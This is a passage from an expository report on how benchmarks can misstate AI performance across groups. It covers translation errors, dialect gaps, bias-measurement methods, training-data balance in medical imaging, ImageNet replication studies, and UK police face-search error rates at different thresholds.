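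Translation errors in a benchmark can make models look worse in some languages than others when they perform almost equally well. Peter, Vilar and colleagues at Google (2025) examined this in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* using MGSM, a widely used set of maths problems in several languages. At first, models seemed to do consistently worse in other languages than in English, even in common ones such as German and French. The researchers then found several translation errors in the benchmark. After they dealt with these and with details of the evaluation method, most of the gap disappeared.

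In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) also linked translation errors to lower accuracy, even after accounting for whether the model had answered the English original correctly. Translating questions and answers separately can cause such errors. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes a benchmark in which this left grammatical mismatches between the two in languages such as Ukrainian.

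Machine-translating a test can also make a model look better than it is. Singh and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were more accurate on machine-translated Yoruba questions than on those translated by people. They suggest the models learned much of their Yoruba from machine-translated text. If so, a machine-translated test would overstate how well these models handle Yoruba written by people.

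Better translation would not close every gap between languages. *XLGoBench* (2026) uses templates to generate algorithmic problems of adjustable difficulty. Models solved nearly all the easy problems in every language, but gaps appeared at intermediate difficulty. The researchers translated templates from the worst-performing languages back into English and compared two Gemini models' results on these versions with their results on the original English. They concluded that translation errors did not explain the gaps.

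*Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) found significant gaps between languages in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and traced them mainly to answers that varied more in the second language. On this account, a model often has the relevant knowledge but produces it less reliably when the language changes.

Rising scores on translated benchmarks are weak evidence that models have become better at other languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) examined a large Qwen model's mistakes on competition maths problems in 11 languages and found that most were failures of reasoning rather than comprehension. A newer model could therefore score higher in all 11 languages just by being better at maths.

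A test closer to everyday use suggests that the gap has become small for several major languages, but not all. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on questions about the day's news over 14 days. Accuracy in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish was within 1.3% to 2.4% of English, but Hindi was nearly 10% behind the next-lowest language. The number of speakers cannot explain this, since far more people speak Hindi than Turkish. The models wrote fluent Hindi, and comparing only questions on the same topics narrowed the gap but did not close it. The study attributes most of the gap to language and to how sources are indexed, which affects whether a chatbot can find the right article.

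### The same questions in another dialect

A test of dialect can keep the problem the same and change only the wording, whereas exams from different countries also vary in difficulty. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark called ReDial. The researchers hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 questions from seven benchmarks of programming, maths, logic and planning in their dialect, without changing the numbers, conditions or correct answers. The writers checked each other's work for naturalness, and people who did not speak the dialect checked that nothing essential was missing.

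| Correct answers in 2024 (%) | Standard English | African American English | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | 11.6 |

Most of GPT-4o's gap came from the planning questions, where its accuracy fell from 78% to 31%. When Lin and colleagues told the model to reason step by step, its accuracy on them fell only from 76% to 66%, and the overall gap shrank to about 4 points. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason this way without a prompt, which may be why its gap was the smallest of the three.

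The gap still existed in 2026. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) rebuilt ReDial, corrected errors in it and tested newer models, including GPT-5.5. Every family of models did worse on African American English. Nine smaller open-weight models lost 3.1 percentage points on average. They lost no more than 1.2 points when Yang translated the standard English questions into other languages or corrupted them with random errors, such as deleting 15% of the characters. Yang changed both the questions and their format, so the 3.1 points cannot be compared directly with the 2024 figures to show how much the gap has narrowed.

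One suspected cause of the accuracy gap is the tokeniser, the part of a model that splits text into short pieces before the model processes it. Tokenisers often split unfamiliar spellings such as "buildin'" into more pieces than "building". To test this, Yang made the nine models read every question one character at a time. The gap grew in five models and shrank in four, so it seems to come largely from what the models have learned.

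*DialectLLM* (2026) proposes that models misunderstand users because they cannot identify a user's dialect. Even Claude Opus 4.1 had difficulty identifying varieties such as Nigerian and Philippine English. But failure to detect the dialect does not fully explain why models do worse on African American English. Yang found that the smaller models did worse on it even though their internal states contained enough information to distinguish it from standard English more than 99% of the time.

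Some of the largest published dialect gaps are misleading. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used software to rewrite questions according to the grammar of six varieties of English. They reported losses of up to about 20%, but only on questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, where accuracy could not rise. Gemma 2B, a very small model, lost 21.6% of its correct MMLU answers when the questions were in Singaporean English. Yet its overall accuracy was 34.1% in both standard and Singaporean English, because it gained about as many correct answers as it lost. Guessing would give 25%, so the new wording probably just changed many of its guesses.

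GPT-4o mini's overall accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.5% in standard English to 69.2% in African American English and 68.8% in Indian English. Pan and colleagues looked for the grammatical features responsible and identified three: "it" in place of "there", "y'all", and leaving out forms of "be", which also caused trouble for speech recognisers. Each alone accounted for at least 45% of the loss on questions where it applied. Developers could therefore close much of the gap by training models on a few common constructions. However, the software's rewrites may differ from what speakers would write, and Lin and colleagues found larger losses with questions written by people.

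### High accuracy without group differences

Some researchers use language models to simulate survey respondents. They describe a person to the model, such as an employed, married woman of a given age in Mexico, and have it answer as that person might. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) show that a high accuracy score is poor evidence that such answers reflect the differences between groups in a population.

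Suppose that 60% of young people, 50% of middle-aged people and 40% of old people in a survey say they trust strangers. A model that predicts 50% for every group is off by 10 points for the young and the old and exactly right for the middle-aged. Its average error is 6.7 points, so its accuracy is 0.93 out of 1, even though it missed every difference between the groups.

Da Silva and colleagues therefore add two measures to accuracy. Adaptability compares how far apart the groups typically are in the model's answers and in the survey. A score of 1 means that the distances are equally large, and both exaggerating and shrinking them lower the score. Structure measures whether the same pairs of groups are relatively similar or different in both. The overall score is

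F = (accuracy × adaptability × structure)^(1/3)

so a model that gets zero on any of the three gets zero overall.

| Prediction (%) | Young | Middle-aged | Old | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey average for everyone | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.93 | 0 | none |
| Young and middle-aged swapped | 50 | 60 | 40 | 0.93 | 1 | 0 |
| Young and old swapped | 40 | 50 | 60 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |

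The last row shows a flaw in the method. Structure depends on the distances between groups but not on their direction, so a model that had the age pattern backwards would still score 0.95 overall. This flaw can only raise a model's score, so it does not explain the poor scores in the study.

Da Silva and colleagues used answers from the World Values Survey on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. They divided respondents into up to 687 groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. They tested several open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, in 164 combinations of model version, question and method of getting answers. Median accuracy was 0.83, but median structure was only 0.06. Predicting the survey average for every group was at least as accurate as the model in 157 of the 164 combinations. This prediction has an unfair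 advantage because it uses the survey's own results. But it contains no information about group differences, so the models' similar accuracy is not evidence that they captured any.

Most models made the groups too alike. In nine combinations, unmodified models made them too different, but structure exceeded 0.1 in only one of these. The researchers also trained models further on answers from Mexican respondents. This brought the models' average answers closer to the Mexican average, but their overall scores for groups within Mexico fell slightly. Someone who checked only the average would have concluded that the extra training made the models more representative of Mexicans. The study used English prompts and only four survey questions, so models may do better on other topics or in the respondents' own languages.

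### Three ways to measure bias

Evaluators can also test for bias directly, but the choice of method can change which model looks fairest. In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) ranked five models by three common methods, using the same list of nationalities each time. They ranked the models separately for gender bias.

The first method used BBQ, a set of questions designed to elicit stereotyped answers, and counted correct answers. For the second, the researchers gave each model about 350 loaded questions per category, such as "Why do women tend to be too dramatic?", and had another language model rate the replies for bias. The third method filled the same sentence templates with different names or nationalities and measured how much the tone of the model's text changed.

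The rankings differed substantially between measures. For nationality, Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ, second according to the judging model and third by tone. Mistral Large did well only on BBQ. For gender, Flan-T5-XL was the best of the five according to the judging model and the worst by tone.

The methods disagreed partly because they count different answers as good. In one BBQ question, a speaker complains that a British friend was rude to all the guests at an event, and the model has to say who is a rude guest. BBQ's answer is the British friend, so Llama's reply that the question was not answerable counted as a mistake, although one could argue that a single incident does not make someone a rude person. The judging model also gave some odd ratings. When the question was why men are obsessed with sports, it rated "They are competitive" as less biased than a longer answer about historical,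 social and psychological factors.

The judging model, Llama 3.1 70B, was also one of the five models ranked, so it rated its own replies. Berrayana and colleagues did not calculate how closely the rankings agreed, and with only five models, small differences in score could have changed the order. They also left out the leading commercial models of the time. The three methods measure different behaviour, so a model can rank first on one and last on another without either result being wrong. A company that wants a model to screen job applications would learn more from testing the model's decisions about applicants than from measuring the tone of its sentences about different nationalities.

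## Experiments on whether benchmark progress reaches every group

An audit can show that a finished model performs poorly for some group, but not how that happened. As developers worked towards a narrow benchmark, accuracy for that group may not have improved, or it may have improved less than for other groups. To find out which, researchers test many models on several groups. They either train the models themselves under controlled conditions or use existing ones that range from weak to strong.

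### Seven mixes of men and women

The most direct experiments vary only who is in the training data. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) did this in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, using models that separate malignant from benign skin lesions. They took magnified skin images from a public archive and removed duplicates and repeat images of the same patient, which left 35,884 lesions. From these they built seven training sets, in which women made up 0, 5, 25, 50, 75, 95 or 100% of the patients.

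A set with more men could also happen to have older patients or more cancers, which would confuse the comparison. The researchers therefore used an optimisation program to choose the images. Every set had about 4,400 images, half of them malignant, with equal numbers of patients above and below 60 for each sex. They repeated the procedure five times with different random selections. Within each repeat, they used the same balanced test set of 1,264 images for all seven mixes.

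They also compared three learning methods. The first trained the model only to spot cancer. The second, which they call reinforcing, also trained it to predict the patient's sex, in the hope that the extra task would lead it to more general features. The third, called adversarial, penalised the model for keeping information that reveals the patient's sex. They ran each method five times on each of the seven mixes, for a total of 105 runs.

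The score was the AUC, the chance that a model rates a random malignant lesion as more suspicious than a random benign one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Overall scores were between 0.79 and 0.85, and no method was clearly best. The results for each sex differed much more clearly.

| Women in training data | Ordinary method | Reinforcing method | Adversarial method |
|---|---|---|---|
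| 0% | better for men | better for men | better for men |
| 5% | better for men | better for men | better for men |
| 25% | better for men | better for men | better for men |
| 50% | about equal | about equal | unclear |
| 75% | about equal | about equal | better for men |
| 95% | about equal | about equal | about equal |
| 100% | better for women | about equal | about equal |

The "unclear" entry reflects conflicting statements in the paper about the adversarial method.

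As the share of women in the training data rose, scores for women generally rose and scores for men fell. Each sex got its best results from models trained only on that sex. A developer who chose among these models with a men-only benchmark would therefore pick one trained only on men, and the benchmark would not measure how much worse that model performed for women.

In a set that was 95% women, about 220 images of men were enough for the models to perform as well on men as on women. But when a mostly male set included the same number of images of women, the models performed much worse on women than on men. Raumanns and colleagues suspect that the models rely on visual cues specific to men, such as body hair, but they did not test this.

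The two special methods helped little in the sets with few women, where they were most needed. The ordinary method already worked about equally well for both sexes in the balanced and mostly female sets, so the reinforcing method improved on it only in the all-female set. In that set the extra task had only one possible answer, so the model could not have learned anything from it about the difference between the sexes, and the improvement may well be chance. With only five repeats per mix, the researchers ran no significance tests. They also built the adversarial model with different software from the other two.

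Balancing the data did not remove a second gap, between age groups. In a parallel experiment of 45 runs, the models did best on patients aged 50 or under and tended to do worse on older patients. This held even when patients over 80 made up 35% of the training data and the youngest group 5%. Older skin has more wrinkles and pigment changes, which may hide the signs of cancer. The youngest group may also have been an easier test. Its cancers were concentrated among patients near 50, while its benign lesions came from all ages in the group, so a model could gain some accuracy from how old the skin looked.

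Raumanns and colleagues then tested the models on two outside collections, one of smartphone photographs from Brazil and one of magnified images from Italy. Scores fell on both, more so on the smartphone photographs. The gap between men and women was smaller on the Italian images than on the original test set. A developer with only one of these benchmarks would have misjudged the gap on the others.

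### The same design with chest X-rays

An earlier experiment had more hopeful results for training on both sexes. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained models to detect 14 chest conditions with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% women in the data. They ran 20 random splits, matched the number of cases of each condition between men and women, and confirmed the main pattern with three kinds of neural network and a second collection of X-rays.

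Models trained on one sex did worse on the other, as in the skin study. Even when the smaller group made up 25% of the training data, its average score across all the conditions was significantly lower than with balanced data. But replacing half of the women in an all-female training set with men did not measurably lower scores for women, and the same was true for men when women replaced half of the men.

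The amount of data may explain why the two studies disagree. Both kept the total number of images fixed, so a balanced set had half as many images of women as an all-female one. The X-ray study used 48,568 images per split, about eleven times as many as the skin study, so half that number may still have been enough. Raumanns and colleagues give a similar explanation for a 2022 study by Sies and co-authors. It tested a skin cancer product trained on more than 150,000 images, mostly of men, and found no significant difference between the sexes.

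Balanced training data does not guarantee equal performance, however. Raumanns and colleagues also cite work by Klingenberg and co-authors, whose model detected Alzheimer's disease markedly better in women than in men although its training scans were balanced by sex.

### A second ImageNet

These experiments changed the training data. To learn whether progress on a benchmark carries over, researchers need scores for many models on both that benchmark and a second test.

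Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built such a test by repeating the steps that produced ImageNet. They searched Flickr for pictures uploaded around the same time as the originals. Paid online workers then saw grids of 48 pictures and marked the ones that matched a category. The researchers chose 10,000 pictures that workers had picked about as often as the originals. They tested models from a decade of research on the new pictures and did the same for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of smaller images.

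Every model did worse on the new ImageNet pictures, and the best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Yet the order hardly changed. The leading model came third, the fourth came first, and AlexNet, an early neural network, was 64th both times. A straight line described the relationship well:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 70% on the old test would score about 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would score about 68.6%. A ten-point gain on the old test therefore corresponded to a gain of about eleven points on the new one. If developers had only been fitting their models to the old pictures, later models should have gained less on the new ones.

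The scores depended heavily on how the test pictures were chosen. When Recht and colleagues used the pictures that workers had picked most often, average accuracy was about 2 percentage points higher than on the original test. On the main version of their new test, it was about 12 points lower. Both new sets had correct labels and came from the same pool of Flickr pictures.

Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model of how the order can survive while the scores move. Each AI model has one level of skill, s. The difficulty of the pictures follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on skill minus difficulty. Then

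accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

where Φ is a standard function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A harder test has a higher μ, which lowers everyone's accuracy, but the model with the higher s still wins. The researchers offer this as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

The formula uses one number to describe a model's skill, so a ranking might not carry over when one number isn't enough. Describing a model that is good with American kitchens and bad with Kenyan ones takes at least two numbers. The winner can then depend on the mix of kitchens in the test, as it depended on the mix of people in the earlier example of models A and B.

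Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked beyond rebuilt tests in *Accuracy on the Line*, comparing many models' accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data across several tasks, including some with satellite images and wildlife photographs. Models that were more accurate on familiar data were usually more accurate on unfamiliar data too, regardless of their design or how long they were trained. The relationship was weaker for some artificially degraded pictures and for a set of tissue images.

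A gain on one benchmark can also disappear when the second task is very different. Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) reviewed 107 papers that examined evaluation in machine learning in *Are We Learning Yet?* In one finding they report, training on ImageNet first helped models read chest X-rays, but models with higher ImageNet accuracy were not likely to read them better. They generally expect progress to transfer more easily between similar tasks.

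### Household objects in different countries

Recognising a stove in another country is the same task as before, with pictures of different homes. It is therefore a harder test of benchmark progress than a second batch from Flickr, but a fairer one than chest X-rays. DeVries and co-authors tried it in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) and found accuracy gaps of up to 20% between regions, according to Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*

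Richards and colleagues studied whether better models had closed such gaps. They tested 98 old and new models on two collections of photos of household objects, which the households took and labelled themselves. Dollar Street has about 38,000 photos from 54 countries, and GeoDE has about 61,000 from six world regions. The researchers matched the objects to ImageNet's categories so that the models could classify them without further training.

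| Second test | Points gained for each point gained on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet pictures | 1.18 |
| Sketches, artistic versions and unusual poses (average of three tests) | 1.44 |
| Dollar Street | 0.53 |

The three tests in the second row are standard checks of whether a model copes with unfamiliar pictures. Models improved on Dollar Street at little more than a third of the rate they did on these tests, so a developer who relied on the tests would have overestimated how quickly models were adapting to new conditions.

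The gains were also unequal. On Dollar Street, accuracy rose almost twice as fast for European homes as for African ones, so the gap between them more than tripled from the least accurate models to the best. The tripling overstates the change, because the least accurate models get little right anywhere and so cannot have a large gap. The ResNets, a widely used older family of models, had an average gap between regions of 14.5 points, compared with 17.0 points for the best model.

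As models improved on ImageNet, they also became more accurate on images from African homes, and ImageNet scores closely predicted average accuracy on Dollar Street. Someone choosing a model for use in Africa would usually have done better with a strong ImageNet model than with a weak one. But if they had relied on ImageNet scores to judge how well the model would work there, or how fast accuracy was improving, they would have been wrong.

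The result was milder on GeoDE, where accuracy improved at similar rates across regions and a higher ImageNet score did not predict a smaller gap. Even the direction of the trend therefore depends on which dataset is used to measure the gap. Dollar Street was designed to include households with different incomes as well as different locations, but Richards and colleagues compared only regions, so some of its gap between Europe and Africa may reflect differences in household income.

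Retraining a small part of a model removed much of the gap between regions. The researchers took a model trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer, which turns visual features into an answer, on Dollar Street pictures. Its accuracy on separate Dollar Street pictures rose from 23% to 77%, and the gap fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points. Part of that gain must come from learning how Dollar Street names its objects. The result on GeoDE is stronger evidence because the retraining used no GeoDE pictures. Accuracy there rose from 65% to 77%, and the gap fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points.

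*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) also found, at a much larger scale, that standard tests can miss progress. The researchers trained models on up to 100 billion examples from the web. Scores on many common, Western-centred benchmarks levelled off, while performance on tasks about cultural diversity and languages with little online text kept improving. A company that checked only the common benchmarks could have decided that the extra data was a waste of money.

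They also found that filtering the data for quality, which usually improves scores on standard tests, can reduce the data's cultural diversity. A developer who judged such a filter by a narrow benchmark could keep it without noticing the loss.

### Models with the same score

A benchmark cannot help a buyer choose between models that score the same on it, even when they perform differently for the people the buyer serves. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and co-authors showed more generally that models with nearly equal scores on the usual test can perform differently on stress tests, which evaluate them under particular conditions.

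Richards and colleagues compared versions of one model trained with different techniques meant to make it more robust. Two versions had exactly the same ImageNet accuracy.

| Version | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Gap between regions on Dollar Street (points) | Gap between regions on GeoDE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep AugMix | 76.7 | 13.5 | 5.2 |
| Texture debiased | 76.7 | 16.2 | 4.7 |

Deep AugMix looks fairer on Dollar Street and slightly less fair on GeoDE. The differences are small and there is only one model of each kind, so this is weak evidence about the techniques. But it shows why a tie on ImageNet is little guide to regional gaps, and why one more benchmark may not be enough to choose between the models.

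### Shortcuts that help one group and hurt another

Progress is most likely to hurt a group when models learn a shortcut, a pattern that works for most cases but fails for the rest. Liao and colleagues describe models that detected collapsed lungs in X-rays partly by looking for chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. The models did well on the test but badly on new patients who had not yet been treated.

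Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied shortcuts by training 500 models on each of six image datasets. In one kind of dataset, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors, so a model could do well by using the background. Outdoor cats and indoor dogs were the minority, at about 10% of the training pictures. In the other kind, the minority was also rare, but the background did not help a model classify the picture.

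When models could use a shortcut, the relationship between majority and minority accuracy was a curve rather than a straight line. Along part of the curve, models that were more accurate for the majority were consistently less accurate for the minority. Stronger shortcuts made the relationship more curved. When the minority was rare but no shortcut was available, the relationship was much closer to a straight line.

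An ordinary test set in this experiment had the same 90-to-10 mix as the training data, so a model's score on it could rise even as the model became less accurate on the minority group. The study shows that such losses can happen and what makes them likely, but not how often they happen to groups of people, because its groups are kinds of pictures.

Developers sometimes try to avoid labelling a second test set by predicting how accurate a model will be on new data. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of such methods, found that they failed when groups were tied to strong shortcuts, which is when developers most need a warning. The methods worked much better on groups defined simply by the type of object.

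Recent work on removing shortcuts has had mixed results. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looked for training pictures that a finished model classified differently after a small, fixed change to the image. The model was much more likely to reclassify pictures that did not fit the shortcut. Using the reclassified pictures to rebalance the training raised accuracy for the worst-served group in a standard set of bird pictures from 57.3% to 80.8%, without group labels. With true group labels, accuracy for that group was 85.8%.

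Fixes can fail when the minority is very small. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) had only two minority cases for choosing between corrected models. A model could get both right by luck, be chosen, and then do badly on the final test. All the corrected models scored much higher during selection than on the final test.

Improving a model on the cases it gets wrong can also make it less accurate on others. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) gave two models that answer questions about pictures further training on cases where shortcuts fail. The more varied these cases were, the better the models handled new ones, but they became less accurate on ordinary pictures. A company that judged the result by an ordinary benchmark would have seen a decline and might have rejected the fix.

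The evidence fits a fairly consistent pattern in which better models usually help everyone when the new cases resemble the old ones, and often when they don't, though some groups gain much less. A group can end up worse off where models rely on shortcuts. In results from 2026, the language models tested on local exams ranked in broadly the same order across languages, but the order of the Whisper versions changed for Indian accents.

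### Why equal numbers are not enough

Many of these studies use test sets with equal numbers of people from each group. *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?* (Wu and Bowyer, 2023) argues that this is the wrong thing to balance when software decides whether two pictures show the same person. If one group's pictures are darker, blurrier or taken from the side, the software will make more mistakes on that group, however many pictures there are.

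They first tested whether the size of each group's sample affects the results. For each of eight groups, they drew 200 people with 15 pictures each, then 100 people with 20, then 50 with 25. The software's similarity scores for matching and non-matching pairs hardly changed. Testing more people makes an estimate more precise but doesn't make the task easier or harder.

Wu and Bowyer then looked at datasets whose makers had presented them as balanced. None of them controlled brightness, head pose or image quality, and some had inherited pictures labeled with the wrong person's name. A wrong name makes a correct result count as an error. If wrong names are more common in one group, they create an accuracy gap that the software didn't cause.

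They built their own test set, BA-test, from VGGFace2, a large collection of celebrity pictures. They kept clear, well-lit, mostly frontal faces and removed pictures that seemed to show the wrong person. BA-test has 177,227 pictures of 8,321 people. The groups are deliberately unequal in size, with 3,631 White men and 188 Black women.

To see what difference this made, they measured how often the software mistook two different people for the same person, using a cut-off set on White men in each dataset.

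| Dataset | False matches among Asian women, relative to White men |
|---|---|
| BFW, with equal numbers per group | 53 times as many |
| Random sample of VGGFace2 | 27 times as many |
| BA-test | 16 times as many |

BFW also comes from VGGFace2, so all three sets draw on the same source. The set with equal numbers had the largest gap. Controlling image quality greatly reduced the gap, but it remained large.

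For a harder comparison, Wu and Bowyer tested five face recognition models on 90 people from each group, using five of the poorer pictures of each person. At a cut-off that allowed one false match in 100,000, the models recognised White men about 95% of the time and Asian women about 80%. The researchers defined "poorer" separately for each group, so picture quality may still differ between groups, but this is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap.

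The most accurate model also had the smallest gap between White men and Asian women. It recognised 98.8% of the matching pairs for White men and 90.0% for Asian women, while the least accurate model recognised 86.2% and 65.0%. The more accurate model was therefore better for both groups and improved more for the worse-served one, the opposite of the trend on Dollar Street. With five models, this is only weak evidence. Gaps also tend to shrink as the better-served group approaches 100%, because it has little room left to improve.

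How biased the software appears depends on which differences between groups researchers balance, and it is hard to know when to stop. In these pictures, men's faces were more visible than women's, partly because of hairstyles. When the researchers compared only pairs with similar visible areas of the face, the difference between men and women on matching pairs shrank by about a quarter on average. When they also removed men with beards, the difference grew again.

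BA-test is also partly circular, because another AI model, FairFace, assigned most of its labels for race, sex and age. If FairFace labels some groups less accurately than others, its mistakes will make comparisons between groups less reliable.

### What a controlled test leaves out

Balancing pictures helps separate the effect of a person's group from the effect of poor lighting or a bad angle. But people do not use software under balanced conditions. If cameras in use tend to underexpose dark skin, a test with perfect lighting leaves out a problem that users will have. A company needs the controlled test to find the cause of an accuracy gap and a realistic test to find its size. Raumanns and colleagues make the same distinction about their own balanced test set.

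The experiment controlled sex, age and the share of cancers, but not skin colour or the marks and instruments visible in some images. Half of the lesions in its sets were malignant, compared with about a fifth in the cleaned archive. That share does not directly affect the AUC, but it does affect how many false alarms a clinic would face.

In the comparisons of many existing models, stronger models usually have more data, more computing power and newer designs all at once, so the researchers cannot tell which of these narrowed or widened a gap. They also cannot tell what would have happened if developers had worked towards a different benchmark.

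A direct test would give some teams a narrow benchmark and others a broad one, with the same data and budget, then compare their models on the same groups. None of these studies did that. Truong and colleagues' simulation of developers and evaluators comes closest, but its developers follow the rules of a mathematical model. Real developers also respond to customers, complaints and bad publicity.

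## What tests of systems in use have found

An organisation that uses an AI system supplies its own data and chooses its own settings, and both can change who is harmed by the errors. Tests of systems in use can therefore reveal problems that benchmarks and controlled experiments miss. The UK police's face search system is unusually well documented because the government published error rates for each group at several settings, and journalists obtained police documents about what happened afterwards.

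### How a police face search works

British police forces share intelligence through the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people taken when they were detained. An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera or a phone, can submit it as a "probe image". Software from Cognitec scores how similar each stored face is to the probe and returns the closest ones. A trained operator reviews them and passes any apparent match to the investigating officer, who is supposed to look for other evidence. According to *Summary* (2025), the Home Office's public account of the system and its tests, police run about 25,000 of these searches a month.

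The match threshold is the lowest similarity score at which the software will return a stored face. With no threshold, every search returns somebody, even if the suspect has never been arrested. A high threshold removes most of the wrong faces but also some of the right ones, especially when the probe image is poor.

Testers measure two rates. The true positive rate is the share of searches that return the right person when that person is in the database. The false positive rate is the share of searches that return a match when the person searched for is not in the database.

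A false positive can make a suspect of someone in the database who looks like the person in the probe image, usually someone from the same demographic group. It does no direct harm to the person in the probe image.

### The laboratory's test

The Home Office commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with about 30,000 each of Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The probe images showed 401 volunteers, mostly extras from acting agencies and teenage police cadets. They included 60 Black women, 51 Black men, 53 Asian women, 45 Asian men, 82 white women and 86 white men. The volunteers reported their own ethnicity and gender.

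The volunteers posed for custody-style portraits and for pictures taken with smartphones and ordinary cameras, and they also took selfies. For 3,513 searches, the testers put a portrait of the volunteer in the database, so there was a true match to find. For another 3,914, they left the volunteer out, so any face the software returned was wrong.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches (99.9%). This rate was almost the same for every group. A buyer who asked for accuracy by ethnicity and sex could reasonably have concluded from these results that the system was fair. Differences between groups appeared only when the testers applied a threshold and counted false positives.

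| Threshold | True matches found (%) | False positives, everyone (%) | White (%) | Asian (%) | Black (%) | Black women (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 11.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 71.6 |

At a threshold of 0.8, a search for a Black woman who was not in the database returned a wrong person about one time in ten. The rate for Black men was 0.4%, a difference hidden by the combined figure for Black people. Among Asian people, men had a higher rate than women, 5.3% compared with 3.0%, though that difference could be due to chance. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 or over (0.1%).

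The gap in false positive rates between Black and white people at a threshold of 0.8 is far too large to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain. The test included 60 Black women, so the margin of error for their rate runs from roughly 5% to 15%. The white rate of 0.04% probably comes from a single false positive in about 1,600 searches. The ratio between the two rates is therefore unreliable, and it also changes with the threshold. Black women had about 100 times the false positive rate of white women at 0.8, but about five times the rate at 0.7, where the software made far more mistakes about everyone.

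At a threshold of 0.85, the NPL found that the differences in false positives between groups were not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the groups were equal, because a test with 60 Black women could easily miss a real difference of one percentage point. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the software found 97.9% of the true matches for Asian people, 91.3% for white people and 86.9% for Black people. A high threshold thus protects innocent people in every group from false matches but makes the system worst at finding Black suspects and missing persons.

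### What the population average would have shown

The NPL's test was roughly balanced. Reweighting its results to the population of England and Wales shows how much a representative test would have hidden. In the 2021 census, 81.7% of people were white, 9.3% Asian and 4.0% Black, which adds up to 95%. At a threshold of 0.8, the overall false positive rate becomes

(0.817 × 0.04% + 0.093 × 4.0% + 0.040 × 5.5%) / 0.95 ≈ 0.66%

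The average falls from 2.7% to 0.66% with the same software. White people would account for 86% of the searches but only about 5% of the false positives. A representative group of 401 volunteers would have included about 17 Black people instead of 111, too few to measure their error rate precisely.

Police do not search for a cross-section of the population, so the NPL also considered the mix of people the police arrest. Weighting its published rates by the ethnicity and sex of people arrested gives an average of about 0.55%. That is lower than the census figure mainly because most Black people arrested are men, and the software made few false matches for Black men.

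The laboratory used the same approach to work out who would appear as the top wrong match. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of these faces and white men 4% when searches were spread evenly across the groups. When searches were in proportion to arrests, Black women made up 9% and white men 29%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people the police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. Black women were still heavily overrepresented at 9%, since they make up only about 1% of arrests.

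Neither 0.66% nor 0.55% is an estimate of how often police searches go wrong, because the real database is about 100 times as large as the test database and has a different mix of people. Its size means it contains many more people who look like the person in a given picture. If its photographs followed the pattern of arrests, it would hold about 190,000 photographs of Black women, roughly six times as many as the test database, and about 13 million of white men, over 400 times as many. At the same threshold, false positives would probably rise for everyone, and most steeply for white men, so the gap between groups could be quite different in use.

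### The threshold goes up and comes down

The police learned of the bias more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey reconstructed the events from police documents in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Police chiefs received the NPL's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order a month later.

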